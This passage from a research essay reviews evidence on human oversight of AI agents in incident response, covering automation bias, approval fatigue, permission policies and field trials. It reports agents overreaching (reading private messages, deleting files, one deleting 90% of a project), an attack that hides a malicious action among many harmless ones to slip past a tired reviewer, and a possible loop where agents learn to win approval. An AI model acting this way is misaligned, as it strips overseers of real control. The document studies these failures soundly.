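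The newer experiments mostly support this account. Kim and colleagues' explanations, which were fluent but hard to verify, made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The sources gave people a way to verify and made them less likely to accept wrong answers. But the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study could confirm only that a text supported the assistant's answer, which didn't establish that the answer was right. Making that check easier would probably not have led them to keep the 15 correct answers they gave up.

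### Checking a runbook and checking a measurement

The two kinds of link in the checkout example require different work. The times below are guesses for an operator who knows the tools and is already logged in.

| Link | What the operator does | Time | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | Open the link and find the restart instruction | 15 seconds | The agent invented or misquoted the instruction |
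| Runbook | Read the rest of the page for conditions | 1 minute | A restart requires that nobody has released code in the past hour |
| Runbook | Look up the release history in another tool | 2 minutes | Somebody released code at 14:00 |
| Runbook | Compare the date of the last test with later changes to the system | 3 minutes | The command no longer covers all the servers |
| Evidence | Open the query and read the memory figure | 15 seconds | The agent invented or misread the figure |
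| Evidence | Check the service and the time range | 30 seconds | The figure comes from the wrong system or the wrong day |
| Evidence | Extend the graph back to the morning | 1 minute | Memory use began to climb at 14:00 |

Neither the quickest check of the runbook nor the quickest check of the measurement can reveal the agent's actual mistake. An operator checking the runbook has to read further and then switch to another tool, while one checking the measurement is already looking at live data and can investigate further by changing the time range.

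A simple formula, which isn't in the maze paper, captures the choice the operator faces. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from a wrong action and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, and a wrong restart leads to 30 extra minutes of slow checkout. The first three runbook checks take 3.25 minutes, during which checkout stays slow, and might catch 80% of the errors. Their expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.8 × 30 = 2.4 minutes. An operator who wants only to minimise the delay should skip them and approve the restart.

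The same check would be worth making if the release time were next to the recommendation and the check took 30 seconds. It would also be worth 3.25 minutes if the wrong action might erase orders and the shop would rather put up with ten hours of slow checkout than lose them. The expected benefit would then be 48 minutes. Reading only the restart instruction has no benefit in this example, because *d* is zero for a runbook that agrees with the agent. The operator would spend 15 seconds and probably become more confident in the wrong action.

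At night, a tired operator takes longer to check and misses more, so *c* goes up and *d* goes down. The operator also acts on an estimate of *p*, which is likely to fall after a run of good recommendations, and automation bias can lower it further. But far more than 50 cents is at stake, and the problem is harder to solve alone. The Kiro agent needed more than 13 minutes for its diagnosis at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and an engineer who had just woken up would presumably need longer. The reasoning from the large mazes suggests that a quick check that really settles the question is most valuable at such times.

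Fok and Weld argue that it is sensible to rely on an AI that is much more likely to be right than the person is, even though this will sometimes turn out badly. An operator who accepts recommendations without checking them for this reason may make good decisions on average, but the approval adds nothing to safety, and the company should not count it as oversight.

### From quiz questions to incidents

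None of these experiments involved an on-call engineer or an action on a running service, but some of their conclusions apply to incident response better than others.

The safest conclusion is that a source that agrees with a wrong recommendation won't help an operator reject it, partly because it contains nothing that contradicts the agent. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that such a source can also weaken an expert's correct judgement, although nobody knows how large that effect would be among engineers.

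Operators probably leave many links unopened too, but the rates of 10% to 26% come mostly from online volunteers with little at stake. Operators answer for the service and may have to deal with the results of a bad action, so they could check more. They could also check less, because they may recognise the runbook's title and assume they remember what it says. Approval fatigue could lower the rate further, since operators see recommendations week after week, while the volunteers saw about ten answers in one sitting.

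The account based on the effort of checking is plausible for incidents, but this is extrapolation because the direct evidence comes from mazes. A maze has one correct exit and a visible wall wherever the AI goes wrong. An incident may have several partial remedies, and the operator may not learn for hours whether the chosen one worked.

Citations may not reduce acceptance of wrong recommendations by the 6 to 10 points that Kim and colleagues found. In that experiment, the sources were mostly accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong, so opening one could expose the error. An agent that has chosen a restart will tend to cite runbooks and past incidents that recommend one, so opening them may not show that the restart is a mistake. Evidence links are more like the experiment's sources, because a measurement from the live system can contradict the agent's description of it.

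## What happens when people approve automated advice again and again?

An on-call engineer may judge the same agent's recommendations for months, and most will probably be right. Decades before language models existed, psychologists studied this kind of work in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals, where people supervise machines that seldom fail.

### Errors of omission and commission

Operators make an omission error when they miss a problem because an automated aid didn't report it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. Approving the restart in the checkout example would be a commission error. If the new release were also losing orders and the agent didn't report it, an operator who never looked at the orders would make an omission error. An approval gate can prevent only commission errors,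 because the operator can't refuse something the agent never proposed.

Both errors are signs of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for and weighing other information. Complacency, a related term, means watching a system less closely because it usually works. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. An engineer who answers an alert at three in the morning may well face all three conditions.

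Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied both errors in simple flight simulations. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

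Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. (The report's discussion gives the first group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but the average it reports implies 59%.) Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six, even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

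They did this even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average, they guessed that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. An operator who describes an agent as unreliable may therefore still approve most of its mistakes.

In a second experiment, 144 students worked either alone or in pairs. Three measures made no detectable difference to either kind of error: adding a second crew member, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction, and telling students in training that they must check each instruction. Teaching students about omission and commission errors helped a little. These students followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

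The second crew member also had multiplication problems to solve, so the pairs didn't have twice the attention to give. Even so, asking a second engineer to approve an agent's actions may not double a company's protection, especially if that engineer is also busy. Skitka adds that the errors persisted in a related study with crews of trained pilots.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating most of an operator's job can make the remaining work harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave people an arbitrary mix of the rest. In the process plants Bainbridge mainly discussed, operators still had to watch the automatic controls and take over when something went wrong.

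Even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log is a traditional way to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators can presumably also click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

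An operator who takes over from a machine needs skill, which fades without use, and a picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge writes that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture. An operator who suddenly has to take over doesn't have it. The plant is also behaving unusually at that point, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

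An operator can't check in real time that a computer is applying its rules correctly if it works faster and considers more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should decide which results to accept. Bainbridge calls monitoring such a computer an impossible task.

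That last argument is only partly right for incident agents. The checkout operator doesn't need to repeat the agent's whole investigation, because the time of the release alone casts serious doubt on the restart. Bainbridge's argument is stronger when a recommendation depends on weighing dozens of measurements and no single fact would refute it.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on earlier research and industrial experience, with no new experiment. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* later reviewed case studies from three fields and concluded that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

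### Wrong advice in clinics

Medical studies differ widely on how often professionals follow wrong automated advice. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites a 2012 systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, in which clinicians abandoned correct decisions for wrong advice 6% to 11% of the time. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, cites a study of automated heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted a quarter of these diagnoses, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs.

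The worst results come from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
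|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These results are compatible with the 6% to 11% from the systematic review, which covers correct decisions that clinicians abandoned. The last column of the table includes every misreading that went with a wrong suggestion, and the radiologists might have made some of those without any suggestion. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also high for a product that a hospital would use.

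In a case that PSQH describes, a pharmacy worker accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, in the order system instead of Dilantin, which treats seizures. A nurse then noticed that the drug cabinet's display didn't match a handwritten entry in the patient's medication record, but trusted the display. An operator could similarly notice that the release history doesn't fit the agent's diagnosis, but assume that the agent has already taken it into account.

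### Do bad predictions harm more than good ones help?

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, tested how right and wrong AI predictions affected nurses' judgement. In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses remotely monitored simulated patients and judged how likely each was to need urgent care, while an AI predicted whether the patient was heading for an emergency. According to AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%, and wrong ones sharply reduced it. The researchers conclude that hospitals should evaluate an algorithm together with the people who will use it.

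In the flight experiment, a failure of the aid did about four times as much harm as a correct instruction did good. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, students with the aid averaged 83.03 correct responses and students without it averaged 71.85, a gain of about 0.13 per event. The published averages imply that on the other 12 events, students with the aid gave about 6.2 fewer correct responses, a loss of about 0.52 per event. Even if each bad prediction from an AI does more harm than a good one does good, that alone is not a reason to remove the AI, because good predictions may be far more common.

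If *p* is the share of events on which the aid fails, *G* is the gain when it is right and *H* is the harm when it fails, then

average benefit per event = (1 − p) × G − p × H

The aid's benefit falls to zero when its failure rate, p, equals G/(G + H) = 0.13/(0.13 + 0.52), or 20%. The aid failed on only 12% of events, so students who had it still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it.

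This calculation assumes that all mistakes do equal damage. If a wrong action during an incident did five times as much damage as a missed improvement, the break-even point would fall from 20% to just under 5%. The calculation also assumes that people would react the same way to an aid with a different error rate, which is doubtful. Users would probably stop paying attention to an aid that failed half the time, and they might be even less prepared for failures that were rarer.

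So the claim holds for individual events in the flight simulation, and the nurse study shows that the harm can be serious. Together, these results mean that an agent's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how a team will perform with it. Neither result means that an operator would be better off without an agent.

### Approving an agent's actions one by one

People who supervise AI agents often have to approve actions as well as judge predictions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were necessary for its tasks. The other seven went beyond them, and included reading private messages, permanently deleting an old timesheet and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

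One group had to approve every action. For a second group, a model had decided beforehand which actions to run automatically and which to send to the person, and it sent all seven overreaching ones. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approved every action (34 people) | Model chose what to ask (44) | Set their own rules (35) |
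|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved, when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreaching actions blocked, in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each request. The 40.3% falls to 32% without one action that few users would mind, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people approved. About a third let the agent read private messages, and the same share let it permanently delete the timesheet. The requests described each action in plain language, so people could have spotted the overreach by comparing the request with the task, but the checkout operator has to find a fact that isn't in the request.

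The people who set their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was waiting for an answer. In this group, 148 overreaching actions ran, 133 of them because the person had just approved them. They also approved 24 of 56 actions that they had said, before the simulated day began, the agent should never take.

It isn't clear why this group approved so much. People with firm objections may have chosen "never", leaving more permissive people to answer the requests. But that can't explain the whole difference, because the group blocked the fewest overreaching actions even when Yan counted the automatic refusals. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

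Yan added more people to this group after random assignment had ended. Among the 94 people in the original random sample, the group with rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything, so the late additions don't explain the result. The difference from the group whose model chose the requests was less certain and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

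Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control. As with the students and their flight aid, people's opinions of the arrangement were little evidence of how well it protected them.

In incident response, it helps to distinguish rules that settle a decision from rules that postpone it. "Never restart the cache within an hour of a release" would stop the agent in the checkout example, while "Ask before restarting the cache" would leave the decision to the operator at 14:20. But strict rules can also block necessary actions. In Yan's experiment, the "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions and 11 necessary ones.

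### Is approval fatigue the cause?

Approval fatigue is a decline in scrutiny as a person receives one request after another. Yan's results don't show it, since the group with the most requests blocked the most overreach. However, 18 requests over a couple of minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget that each request uses up. The reviewers were simulated, so the study can't show how quickly real people tire. Its formula for the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer catches is

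reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where *n* is the number of requests so far and *C* is the number that the reviewer can handle before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, 80% at the 35th and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 agent actions, such as deleting files and deploying code. A model gave each action a risk score, and the software sent those that scored above a threshold to the simulated reviewer.

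| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer for the best result | Dangerous actions that got through | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, sending all actions to the reviewer let more of the dangerous ones through than sending only some. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The test actions also differ from an ordinary week of incident response, because Turan had labelled two thirds of them as needing approval or blocking. An operator who receives four requests in a night would never reach the point at which reliability starts to fall in the formula.

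The simulation illustrates how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the software sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of success. When it sent only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. During a security incident, an intruder might be able to generate that many alerts deliberately.

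In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. Some reports fall into both groups. People may face hundreds of requests in one session, and some respond by switching them off. One user turned off protection against deletion so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

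These reports can't show how often review fails, because people rarely complain publicly about a request they sensibly refused. But they suggest that tiredness is only part of the problem. A request may show a command such as "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Even a rested reviewer couldn't tell from the request whether that code is safe.

When an agent rarely overreaches, its overall approval rate is almost the same whether or not users catch the overreaching actions. Suppose people approve 94.1% of necessary actions, as Yan's first group did, and one proposed action in 100 is overreaching. If they approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions, their overall approval rate would be 93.6%. If they caught every one, it would be 93.2%, a difference the agent's maker could easily miss.

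The approvals may also affect what the agent learns. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn that if developers train agents on users' approvals, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The agent could then get better at winning approval without getting better at its work. They present this as a possible feedback loop but don't measure it.

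### When people do catch errors

Expertise helps people catch wrong advice. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. An engineer who knows that the checkout cache normally takes days to fill has good reason to doubt the recommended restart before opening any link.

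Evidence is mixed on whether accountability reduces automation bias. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, cites flight simulations in which people showed less bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, making pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. A company may therefore not get the same behavior by putting an operator's name on each approval.

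The pilots also tended to "remember" expected signals that had not been there. An operator who says after an incident that the graphs supported a restart could be making the same honest mistake, so a record of what was on the screen would be better evidence.

The flight simulations showed that knowing an aid makes mistakes is not enough to prevent errors. Among the students who had the aid, though, those who thought its failure rate was higher made fewer errors. Teaching students exactly which mistakes people make also worked better than telling them to verify everything. This suggests that "it misses recent releases" would be a more useful warning to an operator than "AI can make mistakes", although the experiments didn't test such specific warnings.

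Sending operators fewer requests might also help, but the evidence is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Turan's result comes from a simulation, and in Yan's experiment the groups with fewer requests blocked less overreach. A shorter list helps only if whoever shortens it keeps the right actions and the operator uses the time saved to review each one properly.

Distrusting automated advice can also make results worse. Students without the flight aid got 16 of the 88 ordinary events wrong, while those with it got five wrong. A nurse who ignored every prediction would avoid the misleading ones but lose the large improvement from the accurate ones. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made a system perform worse because operators still made every decision themselves, and checking the computer only added to their work. During an incident, customers continue to be affected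 while an overly suspicious operator repeats an investigation that the agent got right.

### Loss of skill

When an agent handles the routine incidents, operators get less practice, and the incidents left to them are harder. Suppose eight engineers share 96 incidents a year, or 12 each. If an agent handles the 80 routine ones, each engineer is left with two that the agent couldn't solve. Approving the agent's 80 fixes would keep the engineers involved, but reading a finished diagnosis is poor practice for making one.

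Bainbridge thought that knowledge of this kind develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked, and that classroom teaching without practical exercises couldn't replace that experience. She also warned that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. If that is true of incident response, a team could appear to supervise its agent well for years because its senior engineers learned the job before the team adopted the agent.

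Runbooks already raise a version of this problem, because they can't cover everything and companies expect operators to fill in the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. An agent that finds and follows the right runbook takes over the work that needs the least judgement, but it also removes many of a new engineer's chances to learn how the service behaves.

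Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite studies of automation and AI use that report weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and loss of skill, as well as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also quote developers who describe reviewing an agent's work as stultifying.

This evidence varies in strength. The brain measurements come from essay writing, and lower connectivity during a task doesn't show how well someone can do it afterwards without help. The developers credibly describe boredom, but a bored engineer may still be able to diagnose a failing database. Much of the research also covers people who use AI for their own work rather than people who supervise it. Findings from other fields therefore make it plausible that on-call engineers would lose skill, but the size of any effect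 is unknown.

Some people expect the problem to fade as users adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference explains why adapting might be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt.

Deliberate practice could replace some of the experience engineers lose when the agent diagnoses incidents for them. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on simulators if that was impractical. For engineers, this could mean diagnosing some live incidents before seeing the agent's answer, or working through recorded ones without it. Bainbridge also noted that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require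 the greatest investment in training. A company that buys an agent to reduce its engineers' workload may be reluctant to use the saved time for drills.

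## What has been measured in real incident response?

Studies of AI agents used by working incident teams measure how quickly the agents respond, how much people use them and whether people like them. Hardly any count the wrong recommendations that engineers catch or miss. The closest thing to such a count comes from email security, where a researcher planted wrong verdicts.

### Seventeen weeks at Amazon Web Services

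D'Antonio and Xie ran one of the few published field studies of an agent that cites runbooks. Eight engineers took weekly turns on call for an online data reporting service. Over 17 weeks the agent responded to 232 tickets, 203 from automatic alarms and 29 from customers. It had instructions to search the runbook first, then use other tools, such as log searches, if needed. Each comment on a ticket had to include a root cause, a confidence rating, supporting evidence and recommended actions, with links to the runbook and a similar past ticket.

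In the last nine weeks, the agent also reviewed each ticket after it closed. It compared its first comment with what had resolved the ticket, treated any difference as a gap in the runbook, and suggested an edit that the engineers could accept or discard.

The agent posted half of its first comments within 36 seconds and 95% within 65 seconds, at an average cost of about one cent per incident. Its effect on the engineers' work is much harder to see than its speed. The averages below come from adding up the study's weekly tables.

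| | First 8 weeks | Last 9 weeks (agent also suggests edits) |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Average time an alarm ticket stayed open | 4.2 days | 4.7 days |
| Lowest and highest weekly average for alarm tickets | 0.7 and 12.9 days | 1.0 and 8.8 days |
| Average time a customer ticket stayed open | 7.8 days | 9.6 days |
| Changes to the runbook | 28 | 21 |
| Words in the runbook at the end | 75,662 | 81,858 |

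Both kinds of ticket stayed open longer in the second phase than in the first, although D'Antonio and Xie conclude that incidents were resolved faster. The weekly average for alarm tickets fell from 12.9 days in week 3 to 0.7 in week 8, then later rose again. The agent had been in place since week 1, so its arrival can't explain the drop.

Resolution time was a poor measure for this purpose anyway. If the agent saved an engineer half an hour on a ticket that stayed open for four days, resolution time would fall by about 0.5%. D'Antonio and Xie write that they would have preferred to measure time to diagnosis, but the ticketing system didn't track it.

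The runbook grew by a third over the study, from 61,392 words to 81,858. However, once the agent began suggesting edits, engineers made 14 changes per 100 tickets, down from 36. (The paper's text gives 28 changes for the whole study, but its tables add up to 49.) This second phase had twice as many tickets, and the busiest weeks tended to have fewer changes per ticket, so the engineers may have had less time to edit the runbook.

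It is also unclear whether the longer runbook was better. The researchers scored its specificity with TF-IDF, a formula that gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one document and rare in the others. The average score fell from 0.579 to 0.569, but they were rightly reluctant to read much into this. The word "data" scored 50.09 in one week, while the name of a particular database column scored 0.0082, even though an operator would surely call the column name more specific.

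The study had no control group and no figures from before the agent was introduced, so it can't show what the agent changed. It also didn't record how often the advice was wrong, whether engineers opened the links, or whether a link ever led someone to reject a recommendation. The paper does describe two mistakes. When a rogue internal library caused an incident, the agent found a loosely related runbook that didn't help, and the engineer solved the problem by intuition. In the other case, the agent suggested a runbook step that checked a log file that didn't exist, and a reviewer discarded it.

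D'Antonio and Xie write that human review kept all incorrect information out of the runbook, but they could only know about the errors that reviewers noticed. They also report, as a benefit, that engineers given the same suggestions came to resolve incidents in similar ways. That makes a team more predictable, but the engineers may all make the same mistake if the suggestion is wrong.

### How strong is the evidence for other systems?

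Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for a system by the most demanding test that anyone has reported:

| Grade | Type of test | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | None, only a design or proposal | The design is feasible |
| E1 | Public or constructed data, including deliberately caused faults | How accurate the system is compared with others |
| E2 | Past production incidents | How it does on realistic cases, with the benefit of hindsight |
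| E3 | A user study or live deployment | People use it |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production | Whether services recover better, and what harm the system does |

A grade applies only to the part of a system that was tested. For example, RCACopilot's data collector ran in production, but the researchers tested its diagnoses on past incidents. By these definitions, the AWS study would be E3, which is evidence of use but not of better outcomes.

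Of the 22 systems in the audit, 12 had some E3 evidence, mostly about advice or investigation. None had E4 evidence, including the two that could make changes, where evidence of harm matters most. Researchers have tested one of these two, STRATUS, only in simulated environments. It is designed to undo any change that makes things worse, but its guarantee assumes that nothing else is changing the system at the same time and that every action can be fully reversed. Neither assumption is safe when several engineers are trying fixes at once.

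The other is Microsoft's Nissist, from 2024, which can run the steps its software supports and leaves the rest to an engineer. Its reported time savings come from a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. That may be enough engineers to detect a large difference in speed, but five incidents can't represent the variety of failures in a cloud service, and the study had no controlled comparison in production.

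Zhao and colleagues found only one E4 result, for Narya, an older system without a language model. Narya predicts failures and protects virtual machines by choosing from a small, fixed set of preventive actions. Its developers could compare outcomes over 15 months because the actions were few and each had a measurable result.

Google has since come close to this standard for advice. In an A/B test, AI-written hypotheses about the cause of an incident reduced the average time to mitigate it by 10%, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. Because the comparison was controlled, this is the best evidence here that such advice speeds up recovery. But Google hasn't published how often the hypotheses were wrong or how often wrong ones misled engineers. The white paper also credits Google's AI-generated investigation dashboards with a reduction of about 44% "for supported incidents", without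 explaining the comparison. If the dashboards support mainly familiar kinds of failure, some of that difference may come from the incidents rather than the dashboards.

In an earlier Microsoft study, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) found that security teams resolved incidents about 30% faster after adopting the company's Security Copilot. They warned that other differences between the teams could explain the improvement.

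### A trial with planted mistakes

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured errors as well as speed. The study concerns a Microsoft product and Bono works for Microsoft, but its design is unusually informative. It recruited 167 professional security analysts, who each judged whether 25 reported emails were malicious. One randomly chosen group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and its reasons. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. (The rest got the emails in the agent's order but didn't know about the agent.)

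The agent had judged all the real emails correctly, so Bono planted mistakes. For example, he changed the agent's verdict from malicious to harmless on an email that impersonated Microsoft 365, and attached the agent's reasons for clearing a genuine Microsoft 365 email. This is much like citing a past incident that had the same symptoms but a different cause. Each analyst's queue contained one such mistake and one false alarm.

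| Email | Agent's verdict | Right with the agent | Right without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted) | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted) | 54% | 83% |

Only the differences in the second and fourth rows were statistically significant. At these rates, analysts would judge about 21 of 25 emails correctly with the agent and 17 without it. But when the agent called a malicious email harmless, analysts missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. Citations might likewise improve average decisions while weakening oversight.

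The analysts had reason to trust the agent's "harmless" verdicts, because Bono had accurately told them that 95% of those verdicts were correct. The trial also can't separate the effect of the agent's reasons from the effect of its verdict, because analysts who saw one could see the other.

Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, and that companies should let the agent close emails it calls harmless without waiting for human review. He argues that human review of a verdict is worth little if people mostly agree with it anyway. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time, and most of that gain came from closing the emails the agent called harmless.

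That is a fair argument about cost, but analysts working with the agent still caught 54% of the planted malicious emails, and nobody would catch any if the agent closed them all. Since the control group caught 83%, another remedy might be to have someone judge a sample of these emails before seeing the agent's answer. This would take more time, and it would cause more false alarms, since the control group wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails.

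Average accuracy would have hidden all this. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), an earlier Microsoft study, found that Security Copilot improved accuracy by about 35% and cut the time taken by about 30%, but those averages are little evidence of how well people caught its mistakes.

### What practitioners say about checking

Security staff already worry about the error that Bono measured. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in security operations at 17 organisations. When asked to rate five risks of using language models, almost all gave over-reliance the highest rating, mainly because it could let a real attack through. The interviewers had put over-reliance on the list, which may have made it more prominent, but people also described how it happens. One manager said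 that staff skip a review because it is easier, and when nothing goes wrong they skip the next one too, so the model gradually makes more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

A few interviewees admitted they didn't always check the output. Many wanted to see sources and reasoning so they could check it, but others doubted this would help much. An analyst warned that citations aren't always reliable, and an engineer pointed out that a model can give sound reasoning for a wrong answer. Several also thought only experts can reliably spot the mistakes, which is a problem if junior staff benefit most from the tool.

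Analysts can quickly come to depend on an AI assistant. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports on an AI companion used in one security team. One analyst said that to trust it more, they would need to see how it reached its conclusions. Near the end of the study, another said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

Other teams report more independence from the AI. Engineers at Westermo used AI reports on failed overnight software tests, and *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) found that they valued the log evidence even when they rejected the proposed cause. This is good evidence that people can use an agent's sources without accepting its conclusion, although a failed test is less urgent than a failing service. The engineers found detailed reasoning unnecessary or confusing, so showing more of it might not have helped them.

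*ARGUS* (2026) reports that on-call engineers at one company check each command the agent suggests before running it. Only six engineers took part, and they were assessing their own organisation's tool. Checking a command is also easier than checking the diagnosis behind it.

### Mistaking correlation for cause

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes a mistake that an accurate evidence link would not reveal. Palcuie uses the company's Claude models to investigate failures in the service that runs them. The service caches intermediate results so that a model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new word. When the servers lose the cache, they have to reprocess many prompts at once, and the graph shows requests roughly doubling when the errors begin.

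Every time Palcuie asked about such a graph, Claude concluded that demand had risen and that the team should add servers. Requests had doubled, so a link to the measurement would have confirmed the increase. But the lost cache had caused the extra requests, and the engineers needed to find out what had happened to it. Palcuie had corrected Claude six or seven times. He said that adding the case to its written instructions helped with that case but not with the many others where it could confuse correlation with cause. He thought a new member of the team would believe the wrong diagnosis immediately.

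This is one engineer's experience with the models of early 2026, so the mistake may be less common now. It is still persuasive because Palcuie works for the company that makes the model and is enthusiastic about much of what it does. On New Year's Eve, for example, he asked Claude about a burst of server errors. It traced them to requests with exactly 22 images, found about 200 accounts sending them, and found roughly 4,000 more accounts created in the same way, most of them still unused. Claude's response was that this was fraud and he should stop looking at the errors. Palcuie says that without Claude he would have reported a software bug and stopped investigating.

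Palcuie calls Claude "superhuman" at gathering evidence, but he wouldn't trust it to interpret that evidence. A newer colleague with no on-call training once used it to find the cause of a crash before he had finished reading two pages of logs. This speed helps inexperienced engineers, but they are also the least likely to notice a wrong diagnosis.

### The case for letting agents respond first

Some engineers think that asking a person to respond first is a mistake. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes Boris Tane, who wants agents to handle alerts, fix what they can and wake someone only for a problem that is "genuinely novel". Tane has founded a company on this idea, but the argument doesn't depend on his interest in it. On-call work disrupts people's sleep, and customers wait while an engineer wakes up and finds a laptop. The wait achieves very little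 if that engineer then approves whatever the agent recommends.

Waiting can also do more damage than a mistake. One analyst in Thurner and colleagues' study argued that locking an account by accident is no great problem because an administrator can unlock it the next day, while an intruder can do a lot of harm during a delay. The argument is strongest for actions that, like locking an account, are limited and easy to reverse.

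Anthropic has partly measured this for failures in the system that tests and releases its code. According to *Claude on call*, Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, about as long as the Kiro agent took in its main example. One evening, 44 tests on a new service stopped running. Claude found that someone had switched on a setting that morning and that it was safe to switch off. The engineer asked a colleague to do so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. The engineer says Claude saved him an hour's work.

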